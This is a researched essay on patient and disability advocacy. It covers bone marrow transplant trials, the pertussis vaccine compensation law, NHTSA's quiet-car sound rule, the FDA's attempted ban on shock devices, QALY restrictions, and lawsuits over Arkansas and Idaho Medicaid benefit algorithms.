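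The National Breast Cancer Coalition, a campaign group that trains patients in the science of the disease, had refused to fight for access to transplants until trials had tested them. Musa Mayer, a patient advocate who had lost two friends after transplants, recalls that no other breast cancer organization took this position and that many people thought the coalition rigid and uncaring.

Mayer separates "access advocates", who want treatments as early as possible, from advocates who want evidence. Her example of the first kind is the Abigail Alliance, which relatives of cancer patients founded after failing to get experimental drugs for them. It sued to make the FDA let companies sell drugs after phase 1 trials, and claimed that this would not interfere with later trials. A federal appeals court rejected its case in 2007.

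It would be unfair to blame a dying woman for choosing the transplant. Her doctor had told her it was her best hope, and she would not live to use the results of a trial. But a campaign group also speaks for women who will be diagnosed later, and the rush to transplants delayed the trial results those women needed.

### The whooping cough vaccine

The older vaccine against whooping cough, or pertussis, contained whole killed bacteria. Doctors gave it to babies in a combined injection, usually called DTP, with vaccines against diphtheria and tetanus. It often caused fever, which sometimes brought on fits. These fits are frightening but rarely do lasting harm. The dispute was over whether the vaccine also caused permanent brain damage.

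In Britain, parents who believed that the whooping cough vaccine had harmed their children formed an association in 1973 to seek compensation. The next year, doctors at a London children's hospital described 36 children who had become neurologically ill after being vaccinated. Newspapers and television covered the story, and some doctors publicly questioned whether the vaccine was worth the risk. The share of children vaccinated fell from about 80 percent in the early 1970s to about 30 percent in 1978. Epidemics followed in 1977–79 and 1981–83, and in 1978 alone doctors reported more than 65,000 cases and 12 deaths.

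The association had asked for money for injured children and had not asked parents to refuse the vaccine, so it is only partly responsible for the fall. It won a law in 1979 that paid £10,000 to each severely damaged child. In 1988, after hearing months of expert evidence, a High Court judge ruled that the claimants had not shown that the vaccine could cause permanent brain damage.

The American campaign began in April 1982, when a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*. The programme showed severely disabled children whose parents blamed the vaccine, and covered the dangers of whooping cough much less. Parents who phoned the station got in touch with one another, and some founded Dissatisfied Parents Together. Manufacturers had faced nine lawsuits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981. By the mid-1980s they faced more than 200 a year, and two of the three American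 makers had left the market.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The parents' group had helped to negotiate it, along with the American Academy of Pediatrics, which feared shortages. Families now bring their claims to a special federal court, which pays from a fund financed by a tax on each dose. They don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the child developed a listed condition within a set time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Families must try this route before suing a manufacturer, and in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the act bars suits over a vaccine's design altogether. The act also required doctors and manufacturers to report certain illnesses that follow vaccination, required doctors to record batch numbers and give parents written information, and ordered a scientific review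 of the pertussis vaccine's risks.

### Coincidence and genes

A baby's first seizure often comes at the age when babies get their vaccines, so some seizures will follow an injection by chance. Suppose that 1,000 babies a year develop severe epilepsy for reasons unrelated to vaccines, that their first seizures are spread evenly over their first year, and that each baby has three injections in that year. About 2.5 percent of the first seizures (nine days out of 365) will then fall within three days of an injection, so 25 families a year could reasonably but mistakenly blame the vaccine. Fever from the vaccine would add to that number, because it can bring on a seizure in a child who was going to have one anyway.

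Berkovic, Harkin and colleagues (2006) looked for another cause in *De-novo mutations of the sodium channel gene SCN1A in alleged vaccine encephalopathy*. They studied 14 patients whose doctors or families had attributed their severe epilepsy and intellectual disability to vaccination, and confirmed from medical records that each had the first seizure within 72 hours of an injection. Eleven had a mutation in SCN1A, a gene nerve cells need to control their electrical signals. Such mutations cause a rare epilepsy, now called Dravet syndrome, in babies who had seemed healthy. In all nine cases where the researchers could test both parents, neither carried the mutation. It was new in the child, which explains why families with no history of epilepsy had looked for an outside cause.

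Berkovic and colleagues studied only 14 patients, most of them from Australia and New Zealand, so their results can't show what share of all the blamed cases were genetic. Three of the 14 remained unexplained. They thought it unlikely that the vaccine had set off a disease that would otherwise have stayed dormant, because fewer than half the patients had a recorded fever at the first seizure, brain scans showed no inflammation, and other researchers had not found mutations like the patients' in hundreds of healthy people. A 2010 follow-up in *The Lancet Neurology*, quoted in Left Brain Right Brain's *Alleged Cases of Vaccine Encephalopathy Rediagnosed Years Later as Dravet Syndrome* (2011), concluded that vaccination might bring on the first seizure sooner in children with the mutation. It found no evidence that vaccination made the outcome worse, so it advised against withholding vaccines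 from these children.

### What the parents got right

The parents were right that the system treated injured children badly. Before 1986 doctors had no general legal duty to report suspected reactions, and a family whose child had been harmed by a vaccine had to win a lawsuit to get any compensation. Neither complaint depended on the parents' claim that the vaccine caused brain damage. The fund has since paid more than $5 billion for injuries from many vaccines, and it let manufacturers keep making vaccines.

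No-fault compensation also made it less important to settle the cause of each child's illness. In the early years the court probably paid some families whose children had genetic epilepsy, which was a tolerable mistake because the children needed the care anyway. In 1995 the government narrowed the list of conditions that the court presumes a vaccine caused, and judges later rejected claims where the child had an SCN1A mutation.

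The parents also wanted a gentler vaccine. By 1997 the United States had largely switched to an acellular vaccine, which contains a few purified parts of the bacterium and causes less fever. Its protection fades faster, though, which is partly why whooping cough has become more common since then. In 2024 the country recorded more than 35,000 cases, the most since 2012.

### Whether a group wants the question tested

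The transplant campaigners and the Coalition had the same disease, and both had listened to cancer specialists. But the campaigners wanted insurers to pay for transplants outside the trials, which removed the main reason for joining one, while the Coalition wanted the trials first. If transplants had worked, some patients would have died because of the Coalition's policy, but doctors would have found out sooner that the treatment worked. AIDS activists who pressed for better trial designs were also trying to find out whether treatments worked, as was TAG when it asked the FDA to delay saquinavir.

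This test can't show in advance which side is right about the facts. The people who demanded ddI outside its trials, for example, backed a drug that worked. But a group that wants its belief tested can be wrong without doing much damage, because somebody will find the mistake.

The American parents' group is harder to judge. It asked for research and got a scientific review written into the 1986 law, so at that point it passed the test. But under its later name, the National Vaccine Information Center, it continued to cast doubt on vaccine safety after the evidence on brain damage had turned against it. A group's request for a study means little if no result would change its mind, so it is worth finding out beforehand which result would.

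Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, has been the US health secretary since February 2025. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccination. That summer he promised to overhaul the compensation programme and revived a task force on safer childhood vaccines, which the 1986 law had created and the government had disbanded in 1998. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child, keeping whooping cough on the list. A federal judge temporarily blocked the cut in March.

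Better reporting and a faster compensation court would be in keeping with what the parents won in 1986. The CDC's handling of the idea that vaccines cause autism is less encouraging. Researchers have tested it repeatedly, and a Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no added risk from the measles vaccine. In November 2025 the agency changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out the possibility, something no study could do completely.

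## How disabled people changed rules for cars and medical devices

When blind Americans campaigned against silent cars, their first bill in Congress, in 2008, proposed a two-year study of the problem followed by a binding standard. Every new hybrid or electric car sold in the United States now has to make a sound at low speed. Over roughly the same years, disability groups tried to stop a centre in Massachusetts from giving disabled residents electric shocks. The FDA agreed with them and banned the shock device in 2020, but a court overturned the ban, and the agency was still working on a new one in 2026.

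### What a blind pedestrian hears

Blind people crossing a street walk straight by listening to the cars driving alongside them, and they can tell the light has changed when they hear those cars all pull away. Engine noise also warns them to stop for a car that is turning or backing out of a driveway. *New Risk Situations Related to Low Noise from Electric Vehicles* explains that most of a car's noise comes from its engine at low speeds and from its tyres above about 30 km/h (19 mph). Electric cars, and hybrids running on their batteries, are therefore hardest to hear when turning, reversing or pulling out.

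In 2003 Deborah Kent Stein, a blind writer, discovered for herself how hard it was to hear a hybrid car. *Belling the Cat* (Stein, 2011) describes the campaign that the National Federation of the Blind, a membership organisation, went on to run. Stein chaired its committee on quiet cars, which did its own tests. Volunteers stood in car parks and signalled when they heard a hybrid go by. Some asked when the test would start after the car had already driven round them two or three times.

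The National Federation of the Blind had long been wary of special aids for blind pedestrians, such as beeping traffic lights, because they could make blind people look helpless. It blamed quiet cars themselves for the danger they posed. In *Progress on the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act*, the Federation recalls that others denied there was a problem, and argues that silent cars are nearly as dangerous for sighted people, who often look towards a car because they have heard it. This approach made the hazard a matter of car safety, for which a federal agency already wrote standards.

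The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) held a public meeting in 2008 and then had researchers play recordings of cars to 48 blind people. With little background noise, they noticed a petrol car approaching at 6 mph about 6.2 seconds before it would have reached them, and a hybrid only 4.8 seconds before. With more background noise, the figures were 5.5 and 3.3 seconds. Hybrids were easier to hear than petrol cars in one situation, when they were slowing down, because their electric braking made a high-pitched sound.

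### From the bill to the standard

The 2008 bill had 88 cosponsors in the House, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety*, but did not pass. In May 2010 the Federation, a second blind organisation and the two main carmakers' associations agreed on wording that all four would support (*Key Stakeholders Agree on Measures to Protect Blind Pedestrians from Silent Cars*, 2010). The carmakers had little reason to oppose the bill, because the remedy was a waterproof loudspeaker that their competitors would also have to fit. Congress passed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act that December, and President Obama signed it in January 2011.

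The act gave NHTSA three years to issue a standard, and the agency took nearly six. NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) covers light vehicles. A carmaker can spread the sound over four frequency bands or concentrate it in two, which must be louder. The table compares the minimum total sound level for the two-band option, measured two metres from the car, with the European minimum.

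| What the car is doing | United States (decibels) | Europe (decibels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped, but not in park | 44 | None |
| Reversing | 48 | 47 |
| Driving at 10 km/h | 51 | 50 |
| Driving at 20 km/h | 57 | 56 |
| Driving at 30 km/h | 62 | None |

For comparison, ordinary conversation is about 60 decibels. The sound gets louder as the car speeds up, so a listener can tell it is accelerating. The car needs no added sound above 30 km/h.

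Carmakers petitioned for changes to the standard. NHTSA (2018) rejected their request to let the warning sound stop at 20 km/h, as it does in Europe, but gave them an extra year to comply. A later delay moved the date for full compliance to March 2021. The agency also considered letting drivers choose from several sounds, but NHTSA (2022) kept the rule that cars of the same model, year and trim must sound the same. Unlike a voluntary promise, the standard can be enforced. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled more than 500,000 cars because a feature that played music and other noises outside the car could drown out the warning.

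The rule restores only part of what blind people lost. NHTSA set the sound levels so that a pedestrian could hear a car at roughly the distance it needs to stop, which is 5 metres at 10 km/h and 19 metres at 30 km/h, or about two seconds before it arrives. That is enough time to step back from a car reversing out of a driveway. But walking across a 24-foot street takes about seven seconds, so someone at a crossing without lights can't use the sound to judge whether there is time to cross. Petrol cars often didn't allow this either, since listeners in NHTSA's tests heard them only five or six seconds before they arrived. Dona Sauerburger, who teaches blind people to travel independently, asked about unintended consequences in *Quiet Cars and the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act*. Her professional association had wanted research into how to replace all the information that engines provide,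 a broader goal than making each car detectable.

### Whether the sound prevents crashes

Two NHTSA studies, in 2009 and 2011, used police records of crashes in 12 and then 16 states. Among cars that had been in any kind of crash, they compared the share of hybrids that had hit a pedestrian with the share of petrol cars that had. In Britain, Edwards, Moore and Higgins (2024) instead divided the number of pedestrians each type of car hit between 2013 and 2017 by the miles it had driven. *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles* did the same with later British data, and separated fully electric cars from hybrids.

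| Study | Hybrid or electric | Petrol or diesel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA, 2009 | 77 of 8,387 crashed cars hit a pedestrian (0.9%) | 3,578 of 559,703 (0.6%) |
| NHTSA, 2011 | 186 of 24,297 (0.8%) | 5,699 of 1,001,100 (0.6%) |
| Edwards and colleagues, Britain 2013–17 | 5.2 pedestrians hit per 100 million miles | 2.4 |
| *Comparing pedestrian safety*, Britain 2019–23 | Hybrid 12.0, electric 5.8 per 100 million miles | 5.9 |

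The American design can mislead if hybrids spend more of their time in cities, where there are more pedestrians. The 2009 study still gave some reason to blame the lack of noise, because hybrids were twice as likely as petrol cars to hit a pedestrian while slowing, reversing or parking, but no more likely when driving straight ahead. That evidence isn't perfect either, because slowing down was the one manoeuvre in which blind listeners had found hybrids easier to hear than petrol cars.

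The 2024 British study drew wide press coverage for its finding that electric and hybrid cars were twice as dangerous to pedestrians as petrol and diesel cars, but its mileage figures look doubtful. Its rate for petrol and diesel cars implies that they drove about 3 trillion miles in five years, more than double the official traffic estimates. The comparison therefore holds only if the study overstated the mileage of both groups to the same degree. The police records also lacked the car's engine type for about a quarter of the pedestrians hit.

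In the later study, hybrids still had twice the rate of petrol cars, but fully electric cars, which are at least as quiet, had the same rate as petrol cars, so quietness alone can't explain the hybrids' higher rate. Many British hybrids are minicabs that work in busy town centres, which may account for much of the difference. But most of the electric cars were new enough to have a warning sound, which European rules required on all new electric cars from 2021, and many also had automatic emergency braking. The sound may have helped to lower their rate, but these figures can't be used to separate its effect from that of the brakes or of where people drive.

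None of these studies compared cars that were identical except for the sound, so the rule's benefit remains an estimate. A researcher could make that comparison by following the same models built just before and just after the compliance date. In 2016 NHTSA expected the rule to prevent about 2,400 pedestrian injuries a year, worth $250 million to $320 million, at a cost to carmakers of about $39 million. It assumed that the added sound would remove the whole difference in pedestrian injury rates between hybrids and petrol cars, but the rule would still pay for itself if it prevented a sixth as many injuries.

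Campaigners against noise objected that regulators should make petrol cars quieter instead of making quiet cars louder. Traffic noise disturbs sleep and is bad for the heart, and far more people live beside busy roads than are blind. The Federation replied that it had nothing against quieter streets until it learned that "less noise translated to no useable sound". In its environmental review, NHTSA expected the effect on overall noise to be negligible, because the sound stops at 30 km/h and is no louder than an ordinary engine. That is a good answer while most cars burn petrol, but on a street where every car is electric, the warning sounds would make up most of the low-speed noise, and residents would have a stronger complaint.

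### The shock device

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, houses several hundred children and adults with developmental disabilities and severe behavioural problems. About 50 of them have treatment plans that allow electric shocks. These residents wear electrodes on their skin, and a staff member triggers a two-second shock by remote control when a resident does something the plan forbids. The shocks are meant to teach residents to associate the behaviour with pain, so that they stop doing it.

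FDA's *Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices for Self-Injurious or Aggressive Behavior* (2024) mentions people who have blinded themselves by gouging their eyes or injured themselves until their bones protruded. But staff at the centre also gave shocks for nagging, swearing and failing to keep a neat appearance, according to a 2006 report by New York State, which sent pupils there.

Disability groups had objected for decades to devices that deliver electric shocks as aversive therapy, and three events helped them get the FDA's attention. In 2012 a court saw a video of staff repeatedly shocking a restrained teenager, in 2013 a United Nations report condemned the practice, and in 2014 an expert panel advised the FDA to ban the devices (Mezher, 2016, *FDA Seeks Ban on Electric Stimulation Devices Used in Aversive Therapy*). The agency proposed a ban in 2016 but then took no visible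 action for two years. In 2018 the disability rights group ADAPT held a 12-day demonstration, after which the FDA promised to finalize the ban, according to the University of Delaware's Center for Disabilities Studies. The FDA issued the final ban in March 2020.

The FDA has banned very few devices. To ban one, it must find an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury" that better labelling cannot fix, but it does not need proof that anybody has been hurt. It found that the shocks could cause burns, depression and post-traumatic stress. It accepted that the shocks immediately stopped some residents from hurting themselves, but found no good evidence that the effect lasted. Other treatments, which start by identifying what triggers the behaviour, had generally succeeded even in some of the hardest cases.

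The centre and a group of residents' parents and guardians sued, and in July 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for them, two to one. The FDA had banned the device only for treating aggression and self-injury, and left similar devices legal for purposes such as giving up smoking. Federal law forbids the agency to interfere with how doctors use a legal device, and the court concluded that the FDA could ban a device entirely but not for one use. The decision did not depend on whether the shocks were safe. In December 2022 Congress amended the law to let the FDA ban a device for a particular use.

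The FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024 and received more than 8,700 comments, according to Disability Scoop's *FDA Under Pressure To Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2024). It missed its May 2026 deadline and set a new one for November, as Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda* reports. The White House normally reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Its *Executive Order Review Search Results* for 4 December do not list the ban as awaiting review, which suggests that the FDA had not submitted a final version.

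### Who speaks for the residents

The FDA notes that some people who receive the shocks have difficulty communicating and cannot make their own treatment decisions. The people who have to speak for them disagree with one another.

The law lets the parents and guardians make medical decisions for their relatives, though in Massachusetts a judge must also approve each plan after asking what the resident would choose if able to. Some parents and guardians have watched other programmes fail. In Disability Scoop's *FDA Proposes New Ban On Shock Devices For Those With Developmental Disabilities* (2024), the centre calls the device "a matter of life or death" for a small number of its clients and promises that their parents and guardians will stay vigilant.

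Jennifer Msumba, an autistic woman who spent seven years at the centre and received shocks there, said in a 2014 television interview that she used to ask God to make her heart stop. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), which is run by autistic people, has campaigned for the ban for years, though many of its members have never been to the centre. Its joint letter to the government, *FDA proposed rule banning electrical stimulation devices* (2024), had dozens of signatories, including the American Academy of Pediatrics.

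Each side can call the other unrepresentative. Parents who hated the device probably took their children elsewhere, so the parents who remain are mostly its supporters. Former residents who can give interviews may be less severely disabled than the people still wearing electrodes. The AIDS activists faced the same complaint. Michelle Roland answered honestly that she represented only activists, but that answer would not help an official deciding what happens to someone who can't speak.

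Former residents are the best witnesses to the pain and fear. Parents are the best witnesses to how their child behaved before the treatment and what else they tried. Neither group can say whether the device works better than the alternatives over several years, just as women who had breast cancer transplants could not say this about transplants. Most of the evidence comes from small studies and the centre's own records, and the centre has an obvious interest in the answer.

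Since 2011 Massachusetts has barred the shocks for anyone who did not already have a court-approved plan, so the centre has had to treat newer residents without them. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing injuries, medication and use of restraints between these residents and those with approved plans, allowing for how severe each person's behaviour was at the start. The proposed ban would still permit research on the device under the FDA's usual exemption for clinical studies, so the centre could test its claim that nothing else works for the residents who receive shocks.

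A parent's authority also has limits, because guardians can choose only among legal treatments and normally can't keep a product on the market that regulators have found unreasonably dangerous. This supports the FDA's position if its finding is sound. But if a ban led to residents being tied down or heavily sedated, the campaign would have harmed residents it was meant to protect. The FDA has said it would consider residents' needs in a transition, and following up with all 50 or so would cost little.

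### Why the car rule was easier

Cost doesn't explain why the campaign for the car rule succeeded while the campaign for the shock ban is still waiting. The FDA estimated that the shock ban would cost between nothing and $9.2 million a year, with a central estimate of $4.6 million, mostly for moving residents elsewhere. That is a lot for each resident, about $90,000 a year, but the total is far less than the $39 million that carmakers were expected to pay.

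A loudspeaker was a trivial part of a carmaker's business, so the industry negotiated over wording and dates. The ban on the shock device would take away the treatment for which the centre is known, which gave it strong reason to go to court. The blind campaigners could also show a sceptical official the problem in an afternoon in a car park, and their remedy had no drawbacks for blind people. The shock device's harms are partly psychological and fall on people who may be unable to describe them, so the two sides were still arguing over whether the device was injuring its users or saving them.

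Although the car rule was easy to measure, it took 18 years to get from Stein's first encounter with a hybrid to full compliance. The federal efforts have also done little so far for the people in Canton. The centre had court approval to shock 54 residents in January 2020, two months before the ban, according to WGBH's *FDA Misses Its Deadline to Ban Shocks at Canton School* (2020), and the FDA's estimate four years later was about 50. The 2011 state rule has probably protected more people, because it stopped the centre from adding anyone new.

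## Disability rights law against cost measures and benefit algorithms

The campaigns over silent cars and shock devices depended on Congress and federal agencies deciding to act. A person with a legal right can bring a claim alone, and a judge or official has to rule on it even if few voters care. Disabled Americans have used such rights to challenge both a score that puts a value on extra years of life and software that decides how much help a person gets at home.

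### How much a year of life counts

Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. The weights usually come from surveys that ask people how bad it would be to live with various conditions.

Suppose a $600,000 treatment gives each of two cancer patients ten more years of life. One is otherwise healthy and has a quality-of-life weight of 1.0, so the ten years count as 10 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). The other has a disability and a weight of 0.6, so the same ten years count as 6. The treatment costs $60,000 per QALY for the first patient and $100,000 for the second. An insurer with a limit of $75,000 per QALY would pay only for the first, although the treatment works equally well for both.

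Insurers and agencies usually average this calculation over everyone with a disease rather than doing it for individual patients. The measure therefore mostly counts against drugs that prolong life for people whose disease also disables them, such as boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Disability groups wanted officials to stop using the measure, whereas AIDS activists had wanted the FDA to accept a new one, the CD4 count, as a surrogate endpoint.

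### Oregon's list

Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid to many more poor people and pay for it by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, and Medicaid would cover those above a cutoff. The ranking drew on a telephone survey about quality of life, but it was not a strict QALY calculation, because the commissioners sorted treatments into categories and moved some by hand. Oregon needed federal permission, and the Americans with Disabilities Act had just come into force.

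The federal health department, HHS (1992), rejected Oregon's plan. It pointed out that people without a disability consistently rate life with it as worse than disabled people do, and that Oregon's own commission had noticed this in the survey. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list, but the state's own analysis showed that if every condition were rated 0.5, more than 120 treatments would move at least 30 places, and one would move 161. The department also objected that Oregon would deny liver transplants for cirrhosis caused by alcohol while covering them for other cirrhosis. It told the state to redo the list without the survey, but allowed it to consider cost.

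Oregon amended the plan, and the Clinton administration approved it in March 1993. According to NASHP's *Breakthrough or Barrier?*, federal officials still had concerns about discrimination and asked for more changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Oregon Wins OK to Ration Medical Care* reported that the approved plan left out 120 treatments and would cover 120,000 more people. The objection changed the list and delayed approval by seven months, but it did not stop the expansion. Some of the people waiting for insurance during the delay were presumably disabled too.

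### Federal limits and the economists' reply

In 2010 Congress put a version of the objection into the Affordable Care Act. The clause, quoted in PIPC (2023), forbids Medicare to use a QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for deciding what to cover or how much to pay. PIPC is a coalition that includes the drug industry's main lobby group, and drug companies gain when an insurer can't cite a cost limit. But the objection also comes from outside the industry. In *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with a Disability* (2019), the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, called on policymakers to stop using QALYs. In a 2022 letter about Oregon's Medicaid plan, the council said it did not oppose cost-effectiveness analysis in general.

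A 2024 federal rule went beyond Medicare to cover organisations that receive federal health funding, including state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals. *Value assessment methods* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, bars them from denying disabled people equal access to care by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". Texas and 16 other states sued in 2024 to overturn the whole rule, but this provision was still in the code in spring 2025. The provision covers only the value of extra years, so an insurer can still use quality weights to judge a drug that relieves symptoms.

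Economists have a good reason to want quality weights. ICER, a nonprofit that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, replied to the council that discarding the weights would mean rejecting patients' own experience. Suppose a drug adds no years of life but raises a patient's weight from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years. That is a gain of 3 QALYs, but a measure that counted only added years would give the drug no value, even though disabled people have a lot to gain from drugs like this.

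Asking disabled people to supply the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. If deaf people rate their lives at 0.95 and hearing people guess 0.7, using the higher figure makes a drug that prolongs deaf people's lives look more valuable, but makes a treatment for deafness look much less valuable.

ICER also reports an alternative, the equal value of life years gained. It gives every added year the same weight, about 0.85, roughly the average for the general population. It still counts relief of symptoms in the years the patient would have lived anyway. In the cancer example, the ten years count as 8.5 for both patients, so the treatment costs about $71,000 per unit for each and falls under the limit. The drawback is that a drug that adds ten years in bed scores the same as one that adds ten active years. Reporting both measures seems sensible, because officials can then see how much a decision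 depends on the disability weights.

### How Arkansas assigned hours of care

The QALY formula was public, but disabled people in Arkansas and Idaho had to find out how their states were calculating their benefits before they could object.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for aides who help disabled and elderly people at home with tasks such as washing, dressing and eating. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours they needed. That year the state gave the decision to an algorithm, though nurses still visited and asked each person more than 280 questions. According to *ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for people on the programme, the software sorted each person into one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours.

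Bradley Ledgerwood's care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 under a new algorithm-driven system, though his condition had not changed, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). His parents provided the care, and the family began to consider a nursing home. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and fed through a tube, went from 46 hours to 35. A state review found that the system had cut the hours of about 4,000 people, or 47 percent of those on the programme.

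Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, which let its lawyers question officials under oath and see how the system worked. The head of the responsible division and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm and knew nobody in the department who could. The state admitted that it had lost the data used to set each group's hours. For one client, the state's software and the system's designer reached different results. The Markup (2020) reports that the company running the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, and that this reduced the hours of hundreds of people.

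The algorithm's designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, defended the method but not the way Arkansas had used it. In IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he says he advised states to let existing clients keep their hours or to adjust them gradually, and that Arkansas didn't listen. He also saw no problem with ordinary people being unable to understand the algorithm, since his washing machine isn't simple either. But a family can check that a washing machine works by looking at the clothes, and has no similar way to tell whether a cut in hours came from a correct assessment of their needs, a mistake or a smaller budget.

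Arkansas argued that leaving the decision to nurses had allowed favouritism. That may have been true, but the state produced no evidence of bias. Some people's hours did rise under the new system, but according to Legal Aid, the state produced no data on the size of the increases or cuts.

### How Idaho calculated budgets

Idaho built its own tool to set yearly budgets for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a form about each person's needs, and software calculated the budget from the answers. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described one woman's calculation. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments to reach a final figure. After the state introduced a new formula in 2011, some budgets fell by as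 much as 42 percent. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, so the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012.

The lawsuit exposed how poor the tool's data were. Idaho started with records for 3,512 people. It threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and many of the rest had missing payments or identity numbers that matched nobody. One person had a recorded budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and the data included too few people from one region. The state's researcher argued that the sample was still large enough to be statistically valid. Judge Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested more unknown ones.

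Idaho's staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of people, or 360 to 540 people, too small a budget. The state had never checked the real number. Before the lawsuit reached judgment, people could ask an official to reconsider their budget, and 62 percent of those reviews ended in an increase. People with bad budgets are more likely to ask, so this doesn't mean that 62 percent of all budgets were wrong. It was still a strong warning, and the state responded by abolishing the reviews.

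The budgets were also hard to appeal. An official could raise one only if a person's "health and safety" required it, and the state had never defined the phrase. Nearly 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian to help them. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but the state let people only look at the booklet containing their scores, not copy it or use it at a hearing, because a publisher held the copyright.

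### Why the lack of an explanation mattered

The US Constitution forbids states from taking a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat Medicaid benefits as a kind of property once someone is receiving them. To decide what process a state owes, judges weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to lead to mistakes and how much a better one would reduce them, and what the better one would cost the government. At a minimum, the state has to tell people why it is cutting their benefits, in enough detail that they can challenge the decision.

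Challenging the letter that announced a cut helped people who could not prove that the algorithm was wrong. A lawyer mainly needs the letter to show that it doesn't explain the cut, but needs the formula, the data and an expert to show that the formula gives someone too few hours, and the state will hire its own expert. The agency can't write a better letter if nobody there understands the algorithm.

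In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge rejected the claim that Arkansas had no clear standards for setting hours, the claim that came closest to attacking the algorithm itself. But Jacobs won on the claim that the state's notice was inadequate. The judge ordered the state to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the specific reasons for the cut in writing, and officials promised to fix the notices for everyone, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

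Technical criticism of the tool still mattered in Idaho. The ACLU won early orders because the notices did not explain the cuts, and those orders restored people's budgets while the ACLU's experts examined the tool. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the tool itself was unconstitutional because it was so unreliable. He also ordered the state to define "health and safety", give reasons when it refused an increase, find each person a competent helper for an appeal and let people use their assessment scores as evidence. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, so he told the parties to work out a plan together.

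The second Arkansas case depended on a different kind of notice. In 2017 Legal Aid argued in state court that the Arkansas Department of Human Services had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public and inviting comments. The state supreme court upheld a temporary block on the cuts, which the plaintiffs said averaged 43 percent (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). The trial court later banned the algorithm unless the department adopted it properly.

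### What replaced the tools

The department then readopted the same method through an emergency rule. The trial judge held the department in contempt, but in April 2019 the state supreme court ruled the emergency rule valid. By then the formula was already gone. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, describes how clients made videos of their lives and worked with reporters, and how legislators told the department to drop the system. The lawsuits kept people's hours in place and exposed the errors, but getting rid of the formula for good seems to have taken political pressure.

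Since 2019 Arkansas has estimated how many minutes of help each person needs with each task, which is much easier to check. But the new system classified about 30 percent of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to the later part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three people sued, and in 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000, including legal fees, and to improve the programme for its roughly 11,000 members (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023)).

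Idaho still had no replacement at the start of 2026. In a 2016 settlement it agreed to build a new tool, aiming to finish in about two years, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers evaluated three assessments, and the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale. The publisher then refused to let people on the programme see the manual. In 2023 a judge found that hiding it throughout the process "defies logic", as quoted by the ACLU of Idaho, and the publisher stopped working with the state. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025) Winmill held the state in contempt for missing the deadline, mainly because it had decided on its own to postpone the new tool, but he accepted that nobody had foreseen the problem with the manual.

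The delay in replacing the tool has done less harm because each person's budget stays at its highest level since July 2011 until the new one is ready, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. People who had good budgets before the cuts may be better off than they would be under any new formula. People who joined later have only had budgets that the discredited tool calculated.

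Some of them may also lose services because of the delay. In 2022 the legislature approved extra money to go with the new tool. In January 2026 state officials wrote that they were "back to square one" and that lawmakers could consider removing the money (Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026)). A bill that year proposed cutting $21.8 million from payments to the companies that provide care at home. Idaho was cutting Medicaid payments generally, so the lawsuit was probably not the main reason, but the failed tool gave lawmakers an argument for the cut.

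### The limits of a right to an explanation

An agency that fully explains a cut can still make it. Upturn's *Calculated Need* concludes that states use these tools mainly to control spending on home care, not to meet people's needs. If so, better notices will help people catch mistakes, such as the cerebral palsy error, but won't make up for a budget that is too small. After 13 years on the Idaho case, Winmill wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" at supervising the reform of whole state departments.

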